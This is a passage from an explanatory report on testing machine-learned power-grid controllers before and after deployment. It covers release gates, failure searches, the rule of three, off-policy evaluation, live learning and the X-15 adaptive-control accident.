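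Shamseldein also tried to test the loss of each of 20 heavily loaded lines, but the power-flow calculation failed to find a solution in 19 cases. Shamseldein thinks the solver and the test model are to blame, and that may be right, but the controller's response to nearly all of these line losses remains unknown. All 20 tests of generator failures produced solutions, with rejection rates of about 1%.

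Shamseldein compares the Decision Transformer with conservative and batch-constrained Q-learning, but not experimentally, and rates its risk of divergence on unfamiliar actions as "none". That is reasonable in the sense that the method has no value estimates to diverge, but the inertia test shows that the policy can still produce unacceptable actions in unfamiliar conditions.

### Experts who corrected the training scores

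In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included people in a controller's training and kept its policy fixed afterward. The controller handles optimal power flow, which means choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking any limits. It makes one such choice for each hour of a simulated day.

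The baseline is TD3, a reinforcement learning method that keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one, to counter the overvaluation described above. It learns by trial and error in a simulator, from a reward that penalizes cost and broken limits. In the second version, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 periodically scores the controller's behaviour against operating rules written in ordinary language, and training adds the score to the reward:

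total reward = β · physical reward + α · language-model score

Training reuses the latest score until the next evaluation, so one bad score can affect many steps. The third version adds expert review, typically when violations are severe or repeated, when scores stay low, or when a score doesn't match what happened on the simulated grid. The language model summarizes the recent steps for the expert, who can override the current score or revise the scoring instructions for later evaluations. In some cases, the model had underestimated how serious the violations were.

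The experts therefore corrected only scores and scoring rules. Nobody approved individual actions, and the experts had no role once training ended. Tu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or how many corrections they made.

The fixed policies were tested on ten simulated days for each of two standard grids, one with 30 buses and one with 118. The violation rate is the share of all checked limits that the controller broke.

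| Version | Violations, 30 buses | Cost, 30 buses | Violations, 118 buses | Cost, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 7.41% | 577 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| With language model | 4.26% | 555 | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| With language model and experts | 2.53% | 613 | 8.29% | 178,000 |

On the small grid, the version with experts broke about two-thirds fewer limits than TD3. It also broke fewer limits than the language model alone, but its costs were 10% higher. On the large grid, its violation rate was only about a seventh lower than TD3's, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of TD3's results. With around 400 limits to check each hour, a rate of 8.29% means more than 30 broken limits at a time, which no operator could accept.

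The experiments used one fixed random seed, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training. Tu and colleagues also didn't test whether penalizing violations more heavily in the physical reward would have worked as well without a language model or experts. Their results support expert correction as a promising way to shape a policy, but don't establish that the experts' judgement made the policy safer.

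### What offline training can and cannot secure

The most certain benefit of offline training is that the learner's mistakes do no physical harm. Zetto and colleagues' tree search needed about 40 million training steps, or about 380 years of real operation at five minutes per step, much of it under a policy that still caused blackouts. A simulator also lets engineers rehearse a rare failure thousands of times, whereas ten years of records may contain only a few examples.

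A fixed policy also makes tests repeatable. Engineers can run the same parameters through the same simulated storm twice, or compare two versions under identical conditions. Training is less repeatable. When Shamseldein retrained the frequency controller on the full data set, the rejection rate was 14% instead of 0.78%. Each newly trained policy therefore needs its own tests, even if the data and method are the same.

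Engineers can fill some of the gaps by using both sources. They can replay recorded days in the simulator, compare the calculated flows with the measured ones, and correct the model where they differ. This comparison is most convincing for ordinary conditions, because they make up most of the records, and provides little evidence about the extreme conditions in which a controller matters most.

The hardest events to prepare for are missing from both the simulator and the records. Before the European grid separation, the planners' model didn't represent individual switches. A controller trained in such a model couldn't have practised for the opening of a substation coupler, and records would have helped only if a similar failure had already happened. The controller could also have passed every test in that model, because the tests would have left out the same event. Someone has to notice that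 the event is possible and add it to the simulator, since more training in the same model would still leave it out.

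## Testing a controller before deployment

A newly trained policy must pass a release gate before it controls the real system. It makes sense to run the cheapest and least risky tests first, so that most bad versions fail in a simulator.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits of use | Conditions that nobody has tested | Conditions that nobody has thought of |
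| Scenario tests | Failures in known situations | Unusual combinations of events, and anything missing from the simulator |
| Searches for failures | Particular sequences of events that defeat the controller | How often those sequences occur |
| Estimates from records | Whether the new policy would probably do better than the old one | Actions that nobody took, and rare failures |
| Hardware or digital-twin tests | Delays, lost signals and faulty connections | Physical effects missing from the model |
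| Shadow operation | Bad proposals under live conditions | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| Restricted release | The effects of its actions on the real system | Whatever the restrictions exclude |

A version that fails testing goes back to development. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes review gates that can send a grid project from level 7 of the nine-level technology readiness scale back to level 4. One reason is that a model often does worse on the company's own systems than on the developers'. Grid companies have little experience taking emergency tools through this process. In a survey of about 110 experts that the roadmap draws on, 48% reported that machine learning was already in use for forecasting, but only 5% reported its use for unplanned emergencies.

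### Limits of use and scenario tests

The written limits describe the conditions in which the controller may operate, such as the grid's layout, the range of demand, the number of lines out of service and the age of the measurements. They also define failure. The same controller can pass if the requirement is "no blackout" and fail if it is "no line above its limit for more than ten minutes". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) includes both defining safety properties and deciding when to stop testing in the validation process. If engineers decide in advance when to stop, they can't stop at the first good result.

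The limits on a controller's use should include only conditions in which it has passed its tests, which may cover a narrower range than its training conditions. Shamseldein's frequency controller did badly at a level of inertia well inside its training range, so limits copied from that range would have allowed its use there.

In scenario tests, engineers run the fixed policy through chosen situations, such as a freezing evening or the loss of each major line. Research tests are often less demanding than those a release would require. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) ends each run after 200 steps. At Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step, each run lasts less than 17 hours, too short to cover a full daily demand cycle.

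Averages can also hide the cases that matter, as with operators' review times. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports averages for reward, steps survived and time per decision. The decision time is useful because it includes the time spent preparing and screening options. A release test should also report the slowest decisions and list every scenario that ended in failure.

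In their roadmap, Cremer and colleagues recommend clean synthetic data for the first experiments and real data afterwards. If a controller fails only on the real data, engineers can start by looking for missing or noisy measurements. They also advise keeping the evaluation separate from model development. Once developers have used a scenario to improve the controller, it no longer provides an independent test.

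### Searching for failures

Even a modest grid has far too many scenarios to test them all. On a grid with 59 lines, two different lines can fail at two different times of day in about 141 million ways, counting time in five-minute steps and ignoring variations in weather and demand.

Engineers therefore use *falsification*, an automated search for sequences of events that make the controller fail. The search program changes the events from run to run and builds on the changes that bring the controller closer to failure. For example, if an outage at 17:00 leaves the busiest line with 8% of its capacity to spare, and the same outage at 17:30 leaves 3%, the program tries more outages around 17:30.

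A search for any failure may find a day on which six lines fail within an hour, a risk the grid company may be willing to accept. Searching for the most likely failure is more useful, but it requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) cites Adaptive Stress Testing as a method of this kind.

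A single example proves that a controller can fail, so a search for failures can quickly rule out a bad version. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that a version is good, because the search may have missed the cases where it fails. Finding ten failures also doesn't establish whether they would occur once a year or once in a million years.

### How many failure-free days are enough?

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing on each day, and the days are independent. The probability of n days without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5% chance:

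(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. After 60 such operations, the risk of a complication could still be as high as 5%.

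To show that a controller fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, engineers need about 30,000 failure-free days, or 82 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of days tested, so they need about 47,000 days. This target is not especially strict, because a company with 100 controllers that each failed once in 10,000 days would have a failure about every 100 days.

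The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance is 3 divided by the target rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

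A simulator can easily run 30,000 days. That is about 8.6 million five-minute steps, fewer than the 40 million that Zetto and colleagues' tree search used in training. However, the resulting bound applies only to simulated days, and only if those days are independent. If engineers make 30,000 test days by slightly varying 300 recorded ones, the test still contains only 300 days' worth of weather. For failures that depend on the weather, the bound may then be closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

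### Testing rare events more often

Engineers can run fewer tests by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose severe storms occur on 1 day in 1,000, and the controller can fail only on those days. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 days then means failure on 1 storm day in 10. By the rule of three, 30 storm days without a failure support the same bound as 30,000 randomly chosen days without one.

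The reduction in testing depends on both assumptions. If storms actually occur on 1 day in 200, the same 30 tests support a bound of only 1 in 2,000. If the controller can also fail in calm weather, the storm tests provide no evidence about the 99.9% of days that are calm, and engineers need to test about 30,000 calm days to get a bound of 1 in 10,000 for those.

*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to many kinds of events. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution q in which dangerous events are more common than in reality, and then correct for this:

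estimated failure probability = (1/n) · Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here F is 1 if the controller fails in scenario x_i and 0 otherwise, and p is the scenario's real-world probability. If storms occur on 1 in 1,000 real days but make up half the test days, each storm failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. Twenty storm failures in 1,000 test days then give an estimate of 20 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 failure in 25,000 days.

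This also assumes that p is right, but people have little data on the events that matter here. Adaptive methods adjust q after each batch of tests, based on the results so far. They can become very efficient at measuring one kind of failure while missing another that hasn't yet appeared.

Mcity, a test centre for automated vehicles at the University of Michigan, describes a related method for cars, in which researchers remove long uneventful stretches from the driving data and keep dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. This works if people can tell which moments are dangerous. On a power grid, a wrong measurement on a quiet night might look harmless until demand rises the next morning.

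### Estimating a new policy from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would perform from records made under an old one, without running the new policy. The basic method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a weighted return for each recorded run τ:

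X = R(τ) · ∏ π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

R(τ) is the run's total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the ratios for all the steps. Each ratio compares how likely the two policies are to take the recorded action a_t in state s_t. The estimate is the average of X over all runs.

Suppose each run has only one decision. The old policy changed generation in 80 of 100 runs, with an average return of 0.5, and switched a line in the other 20, with an average return of 0.9. The new policy would change generation 40% of the time and switch a line 60% of the time. Each run that changed generation gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each run that switched a line gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new policy's estimated average return is (80 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 × 0.9)/100 = 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the old policy.

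Actions that the old policy never took are a problem here, as in offline reinforcement learning. Thomas and colleagues prove that such gaps in the records can lower the estimate's expected value but never raise it, because returns can't be negative. A lower bound therefore remains valid, but it may be too low to be useful. A conventional controller that always responds to a state the same way provides no evidence about alternatives. Human operators vary their responses, but they don't record how likely they were to choose each action, so engineers have to estimate the probabilities in the denominator.

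An average can also be high by luck, because a few runs may have enormous weights. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound. They first cap every weighted return at a threshold c, so that Y_i = min(X_i, c). Capping can only reduce the true average, so a lower bound for the capped values is also valid for the original ones. They then subtract two safety margins. With the same c for every run, the new policy's expected return ρ satisfies

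ρ ≥ mean(Y) − √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the sample variance of the capped values, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A low c throws away more of the average, while a high c makes the last margin larger. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data in the bound.

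The comparison with older bounds used a standard toy problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Over 100,000 runs of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191. The new method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154, while the older methods gave 0.055, −129,703 and −5,831,000. The negative bounds are uninformative because a return can't be below zero. Their formulas allow for the largest possible weighted return, which was over a billion, although the largest in the data was about 316.

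### Why long runs are a problem

A run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one prefers the first by 60% to 40%. The ratio is then 1.2 for each first action in the record and 0.8 for each second action. After 50 steps, the weight is 1.2^50, or about 9,100, if the run contains only first actions, and about 1/70,000 if it contains only second actions. On a grid with five-minute steps, 50 steps take just over four hours.

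Dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives a rough estimate of how many runs of the new policy they are worth. In this example, the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. After 50 steps, it takes about seven recorded runs to match one run of the new policy. After a full day of 288 steps, it takes about 80,000.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even with a popular variant designed to reduce variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state, but those frequencies are hard to estimate from the records. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows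 that such alternatives don't always reduce the variance when runs have a fixed length.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out states that don't affect the return, which may suit power grids because they run uneventfully much of the time. A hand-written rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of capacity can help in a similar way. If both policies follow the rule, the ratio at those steps is 1. A month with only 30 busier steps is then as hard to evaluate as a run of 30 steps, which is manageable if the policies are similar.

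Other methods need less data because they make stronger assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) fits a model of the environment to the records and calculates approximate bounds from it, which brings back the risk that the model is wrong. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that Thomas and colleagues' bound may need about 10 million runs to be tight, and obtains much tighter bounds in its own test. Its method assumes that similar states and actions have similar values. On a power grid, this assumption is doubtful near a limit, because a line at 99% of its capacity may stay in service while one at 101% may trip.

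Estimates from records are also a poor way to show that failures are rare. Suppose the return is 1 for a day without failure and 0 otherwise, the new policy is identical to the old one, and no failure ever occurred. All the weights are 1 and the variance is zero, but with c = 1 the last margin in the bound is still about 8.6/n. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 days would take about 86,000 recorded days, nearly three times as many as the rule of three requires. These estimates are more useful for rejecting a policy that looks worse than the present one.

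### From the test bench to the live grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual control computer to a simulator that sends and receives the same signals as the grid. They can delay messages, cut the connection or feed in a frozen measurement. The test can reveal, for example, that a meter reports imports as positive numbers when the policy was trained on data that recorded them as negative. A digital twin is a simulator that engineers keep matched to one particular system using its measurements. It can represent the system's current switch positions and equipment, but if its equations leave out a mechanism, updating it with measurements won't necessarily correct the resulting errors.

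Connections like these often cause trouble. In Cremer and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents had difficulty integrating new tools with older systems, and 65% named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier. The roadmap recommends shared test facilities with both physical and virtual equipment, so that grid companies can split the cost.

Shadow operation tests the new version on the live grid without putting the grid at risk. The controller receives the same measurements as the control room, and engineers record its proposed actions but don't carry them out. They can then check how often it responds too late, proposes a forbidden action or disagrees with the operators. With a decision every five minutes, 99% agreement still leaves about three disagreements a day. These deserve individual review, because either the controller or the operator may be wrong.

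When the controller and operator disagree, shadow operation doesn't test how the controller would handle the results of its own proposal. Suppose the controller proposes splitting a substation at 18:00, but the operator changes generation instead. The measurements the controller receives at 18:05 reflect the operator's action, so engineers can't tell from shadow operation whether the controller would have switched the substation back and forth all evening. They can continue the run from 18:00 in a simulator, with the simulator's usual errors. A shadow period without failures is also limited evidence about rare events. Even if engineers could judge every proposal correctly, 90 days without a failure would support an upper bound of only 1 in 30 on the daily probability of failure.

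In a restricted release, the controller acts on the real system for the first time, with limits on where, when and how. It might control one substation, in mild weather, with an operator approving each action and a fallback controller ready to take over. Safety depends mainly on these limits reducing the harm a mistake can do, because there have been too few failure-free days to prove much. A trial in spring provides hardly any evidence about winter evenings, so engineers should relax the limits gradually and decide beforehand which results will make them stop.

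Thomas and colleagues demonstrate a staged release with a simulator of a company's website, where a policy chooses which of two types of advertisement to show. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 decisions. With 2 million recorded runs, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, which guaranteed only a tiny improvement at that confidence level. Another 3 million runs of the old policy raised the bound to 0.0803. They then collected 1 million runs of the new policy and combined all the data, which gave a bound of about 0.081 (the article prints 0.81, evidently a misprint). A website can collect millions of runs fairly quickly, but if each run were a day on one grid, 2 million would take almost 5,500 years.

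### Which controller the evidence is about

The rule of three assumes the same failure probability on every day, so it applies to one fixed set of parameters. If engineers replace the policy halfway through 30,000 failure-free days, each version has only 15,000 days of evidence, and the upper bound on its daily failure probability is 1 in 5,000. If the parameters change every day, each version has only one day of evidence. The approximation 3/n doesn't work for n = 1, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost no assurance. This is a serious problem for live learning unless the evidence for one version also applies to the next.

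Engineers can reuse some earlier test results when they update a controller. In a repeatable simulator, they can give the new version the states from each earlier test and compare its actions with the old version's. If every action in a run matches, the result will be the same, but if any action differs, they have to simulate the run again from the first difference.

This comparison also gives a bound on the new version's failure rate:

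P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the versions differ on that day and the new one fails)

Suppose the old version's daily probability of failure is bounded at 1 in 10,000, and the two versions act differently on 1 day in 1,000. Without further tests, the new version's bound is 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 1 in 900. If engineers test the new version on 30 randomly chosen days on which the versions differ, and it doesn't fail, the second term falls to about 0.001 × 0.1 and the total to about 1 in 5,000. Because this combines two 95% bounds, the overall confidence is at least 90%. The calculation also depends on a reliable estimate of how often the versions differ. A small change in the parameters doesn't guarantee that they rarely differ, since it may reverse many close decisions.

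Engineers can take a similar approach when conditions change only in frequency. If storms become twice as common but are no different in kind, engineers can keep the failure rate for storm days and double its weight in the overall estimate. A new power line changes how current flows every day, so the old results may not apply even to an unchanged policy. Tests of unchanged parts, such as communication links, remain useful in both cases. A retrained controller must go through pre-deployment testing again, but engineers may be able to reuse some of the earlier evidence.

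### Many controllers on one grid

A controller can pass every test when run alone and still cause problems when run with others. Suppose a line is 50 megawatts over its limit, and two controllers each respond by moving 50 megawatts to the same alternative route. Either response would have been enough, but together they move 100 megawatts, which may overload the other route. Both controllers may then move the power back.

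*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates a different form of interaction. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. All of them lose heavily if supply and demand don't match. "Social welfare" is the combined benefit of consumption minus the cost of generation and a penalty for any mismatch. At each iteration, one randomly selected generator or aggregator can change its choice. It usually picks an option with a high payoff but occasionally a poor one.

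Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one of four advantages that AI might provide: considering every possible option instead of only those close to their current choice, making decisions more often, losing communication half as often, or picking the best option more reliably. The number of AI-enabled operators ranged from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 iterations each time.

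Of the four advantages, only the wider range of options came with a drop in performance. With one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, welfare rose and then stayed fairly stable. With larger numbers it rose faster, but more and more runs fell to a much lower level and stayed there. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to occasional bad choices. An operator with every option available can make a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to compensate because it is the wrong type or its options are too limited. When the AI-enabled operators could consider only nearby options but kept their other advantages, the runs settled at a level much better than the low one, but far worse than the average with only a few AI-enabled operators.

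This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and its researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of the model they built on. The paper's model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and none of its operators is a learned controller. Every operator in the original model could already consider every option, so the paper's new element was the caution of the operators without AI. RAND's popular summary describes simulations of "a working power grid" and says operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but in the working paper those without AI only had fewer options for correcting a mistake.

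The simulations show that a system can behave well with a few installations and badly with many, even though each operator follows the same rules throughout. Neither shadow operation nor a restricted release of one controller would reveal this. Engineers can test for it by simulating many copies of the controller together with the other automatic systems on the grid. The written limits of use should then state how many copies may operate at once and how large a change each may make in a single step.

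## Learning while the controller is in operation

A policy that passed its checks before release may no longer work well after companies build power lines, close power stations and connect solar farms. Learning during operation could keep the policy up to date.

Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a fixed neural network can do on an unfamiliar grid in *PowerModelsGAT-AI*. Their network predicts voltages and generator outputs, which engineers normally find by solving the power-flow equations. They trained it on 12 simulated grids with up to 300 buses and then tested it on one with 1,354. Its voltage errors averaged 13% of the range of voltages, and its squared errors were over three times those of a model that always predicts the average. After training on the new grid, the errors fell below 2%. A single new power line is a much smaller change than a whole new grid,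 so it would usually degrade a fixed controller less.

*Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for learning in operation. The researchers argue that more training data alone can't solve the problem, and cite driverless cars that repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. Their proposed network continually predicts its own sensor readings and uses the errors to update its parameters, so it needs no labelled data. However, they leave the full stability proof and the tests on actual tasks to other papers.

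Some systems can adapt without changing their parameters. Jin's *Robustness → Antifragility* describes a detector for previously unseen cyberattacks on industrial control systems. The detector is a pretrained network whose input includes recent data, roughly labeled by simple rules. According to Jin's slides, it detects about 85% of attacks with no further training.

### How a controller changes its own data

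Lippi distinguishes three errors in a neural-network controller trained offline. The *closed-loop identification error* arises while engineers collect the training data. They can't switch off the existing controller of an unstable system, so the records contain that controller's reactions to unmeasured disturbances. For example, when demand on a power grid jumps, the frequency falls and the controller raises generation. If the records leave out the jump in demand, a network could learn that raising generation lowers the frequency.

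The *action error* arises at deployment. The new controller acts differently from the one that produced the data, so it takes the system into different states. Let θ̃ be the difference between the trained parameters and the best ones for the task, and Δx the resulting deviation from the ideal path. For small deviations,

Δx_{k+1} ≈ Φ·Δx_k + Λθ̃

Φ describes how much of a deviation remains one step later, and Λθ̃ is the push that the parameter error adds at each step. Once the deviation stops growing, Δx is the same on both sides, which gives

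Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In a system with one variable, Φ = 0.9 and a push of 0.02, the deviation grows from 0.02 to 0.038 to 0.054 and eventually reaches 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, ten times the push. With Φ = 0.5 it would reach only 0.04. A system that recovers slowly therefore magnifies small errors in its controller.

The cost of the deviation is roughly ½·ΔxᵀHΔx, where H measures how steeply the cost curves upward around the ideal path. Doubling the deviation quadruples the cost. Lippi's conclusion that any deviation guarantees worse performance is slightly too strong, because H can be zero in some directions. The formula also doesn't show that the error is large. If training gets close to the best parameters, the deviation may be small enough to accept.

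Once live learning begins, the learner has a *tracking error*, which is the gap between its current parameters and the best ones at that moment. The gap persists because the best parameters depend on the state of the system, which keeps changing.

### How fast a controller can safely learn

In Lippi's analysis, each update moves the parameters against the slope of the loss:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − Γ∇L̄(θ_k)

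L̄ is the loss after the system has settled with those parameters, and Γ is a matrix of learning rates. The loss falls with every update, until the slope reaches zero, if

λ_max(Γ) < 2/L_θ

Here λ_max(Γ) is the largest learning rate in any direction, and L_θ is the maximum curvature of the loss. For a single parameter with L̄ = 2θ², the slope is 4θ and the curvature is 4, so the learning rate must stay below 0.5. A rate of 0.1 multiplies θ by 0.6 at each update, so θ moves steadily towards its best value, 0. A rate of 0.4 multiplies θ by −0.6, so it overshoots 0 but still gets closer. A rate of 0.6 multiplies θ by −1.4, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

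The proof assumes that the physical system settles much faster than the controller learns, but the inequality does not include the settling time. If the loss is nearly flat, 2/L_θ is large, and the inequality allows learning rates that may be too high for the machine. Engineers have to ensure in some other way that learning stays much slower than control.

They also need to know L_θ. Lippi calls it intractable to compute during operation, and intractable to bound mathematically even for the paper's simple simulated system. The paper's experiment instead uses *gradient clipping*, which caps the size of the slope at 0.5. This limits how far one update can move the parameters but doesn't enforce the inequality. In the one-parameter example with a rate of 0.6, clipping stops the overshoots from growing, but θ can jump between 0.125 and −0.175 forever.

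### The oscillator experiment

Lippi tested these ideas on the simulated exoskeleton joint:

x_{k+1} = 1.05x_k + 0.15x_k³ + u_k + w_k

x is the joint's angle in radians, u is the control action, and w is random noise. Without control, a small angle grows by about 5% per step. A conventional controller, which responds to the error and its rate of change, kept the joint stable while it followed a gentle wave of ±0.3 radians for 150 steps. A network with eight hidden units learned from these data what the conventional controller had missed. The joint then had to follow a much larger wave, with the conventional controller still active and the network adding a correction.

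The joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 trials with the frozen network. The following averages cover only the other 36. The last column is the root-mean-square error, converted to degrees.

| Controller | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 | 26° |
| With frozen network | 0.1218 | 20° |
| With live learning and clipping | 0.0044 | 4° |
| With live learning at a very low rate | 0.7096 | 48° |
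| With live learning at a high rate, without clipping | 19.3110 | 252° |

Live learning reduced the mean squared error by 96% compared with the frozen network when it was well tuned, but was worse than using no network when it was badly tuned. A few very bad runs probably raised the slow learner's average error, since the standard deviation was about five times the mean. The fast learner drove the joint close to its limits of ±5 radians (±286°).

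The experiment is weaker evidence against offline training than the 64 failures suggest. At 0.3 radians, the cubic term 0.15x³ adds only 0.004 radians per step, so the training data contained almost no sign of it. At 1 radian it adds 0.15, about 37 times as much. The frozen network was therefore working outside its training data from the start, regardless of its own actions. A fairer comparison would include a network trained offline on large movements, which the experiment lacked.

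The theory also doesn't account for the frozen network's failures. The formula for the deviation assumes that the system remains stable with any fixed parameters, but in most trials it didn't. Lippi attributes this to a small initial deviation that pushed the joint into a region where the local analysis no longer applies. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Model reference adaptive control, a much simpler classical method that adjusts the parameters of a fixed formula during operation, did almost as well as the neural network. Its mean squared error was 0.0062, or a typical error of about 4.5°. The results support adaptation in this system but give little reason to adapt a whole neural network. They come from one simulated joint with a conventional controller in place throughout. Lippi leaves to future work tests on hardware and on machines with several joints, whose movements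 affect each other.

### Learning requires experiments

A reinforcement learner's trial actions can cause harm on a live grid. If a controller decides every five minutes and picks a random action 1% of the time, it makes about three random choices a day. If one in a thousand of those causes an outage, the random choices alone cause about one outage a year. Lippi also considers such exploratory noise dangerous on hardware like exoskeletons. A run-time check can block trials it predicts are unsafe, but the controller then learns nothing from them.

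A controller that doesn't vary its actions to experiment may have too little to learn from. Control engineers call the required variation *persistent excitation*. Lippi describes an "identifiability trap" in which good control holds the system so steady that the data no longer show how the system works.

For example, a controller estimates how much a change in one generator's output affects the flow on a line. Random changes in the flow have a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. If the controller changes the generator's output by 50 megawatts each time, the standard error of its estimate after n changes is 5/(50√n) = 0.1/√n. If good control requires changes of only 5 megawatts, the standard error is 1/√n, so the controller needs 100 times as many observations for the same precision.

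More data don't help if the controller's actions always follow the same pattern. Suppose the controller always changes two generators by equal amounts, and raising each by one megawatt adds 0.4 megawatts to the flow on the line. The first generator might account for 0.3 and the second for 0.1, or the other way round. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and the learner's parameters can drift from one to the other without increasing the error. If the second generator fails and the controller has to relieve the line with the first alone, cutting its output by 100 megawatts might reduce the flow by 30 megawatts or by only 10.

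Engineers can vary the two generators separately on a quiet day, when a mistake would do little harm. They can also stop updates whenever recent data contain too little variation. Lippi suggests storing and reusing older, more varied data, which reduces the need for new experiments. Operators' corrections also provide information, since people sometimes choose actions that the controller wouldn't have tried.

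### The X-15 and its changing gains

An aircraft's control surfaces have less effect in thin air, so the controller needs a higher gain there. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, flew from dense air almost to a vacuum and back in about 12 minutes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how a system on one of these planes adjusted its gains without measuring the air. It raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. This constant slight oscillation gave the system information to learn from throughout the flight.

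Over 65 flights, the system made the plane respond almost identically in nearly all aerodynamic conditions, even though its designers didn't know the plane's aerodynamics accurately. It also compensated for some electronic failures so well that pilots generally didn't notice them. But NASA reports that pilots' commands and other disturbances sometimes lowered the gain when it needed to be high. At other times the gain rose too high, and because parts of the system had reached their electrical or mechanical limits, the plane's motions grew instead of dying out.

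On 15 November 1967, the X-15 entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet (70 kilometres) and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. It broke up, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

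Accounts differ on how much the adaptive system was to blame. According to NASA's summary of the investigation, the accident board concluded that Adams had let the plane turn away from its heading because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. An electrical disturbance had also made the controls less effective and increased his workload. The adaptive system then caused the plane to break up during re-entry. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* omits the earlier causes and quotes an unnamed NASA report that blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

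In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the accident in a simulation with a detailed model of the adaptive controller. The simulation supports the view that the controller contributed, but it can't establish what distracted the pilot. The accident is best seen as a failure of live adaptation after other problems had already put the plane in an abnormal state. This is relevant to power grids because a grid controller matters most when several things have already gone wrong.

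The fatal accident happened on the plane's 65th and last flight. By the rule of three, the 64 earlier flights without a loss showed only that the risk of losing the plane was probably below about 4.7% per flight.

### When a stability proof leaves out fast dynamics

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulation that adaptive controllers with stability proofs could still become unstable. The proofs assumed that engineers knew the general form of the system's dynamics. In the best-known counterexample, engineers model the system as 2/(s + 1), a simple delayed response, where s is the variable they use to describe changes over time. The actual system also contains a faster part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which has little effect on slow movements.

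With a feedback gain k, small deviations die out if every solution for s has a negative real part:

- Modelled system: s + 1 + 2k = 0
- Actual system: s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

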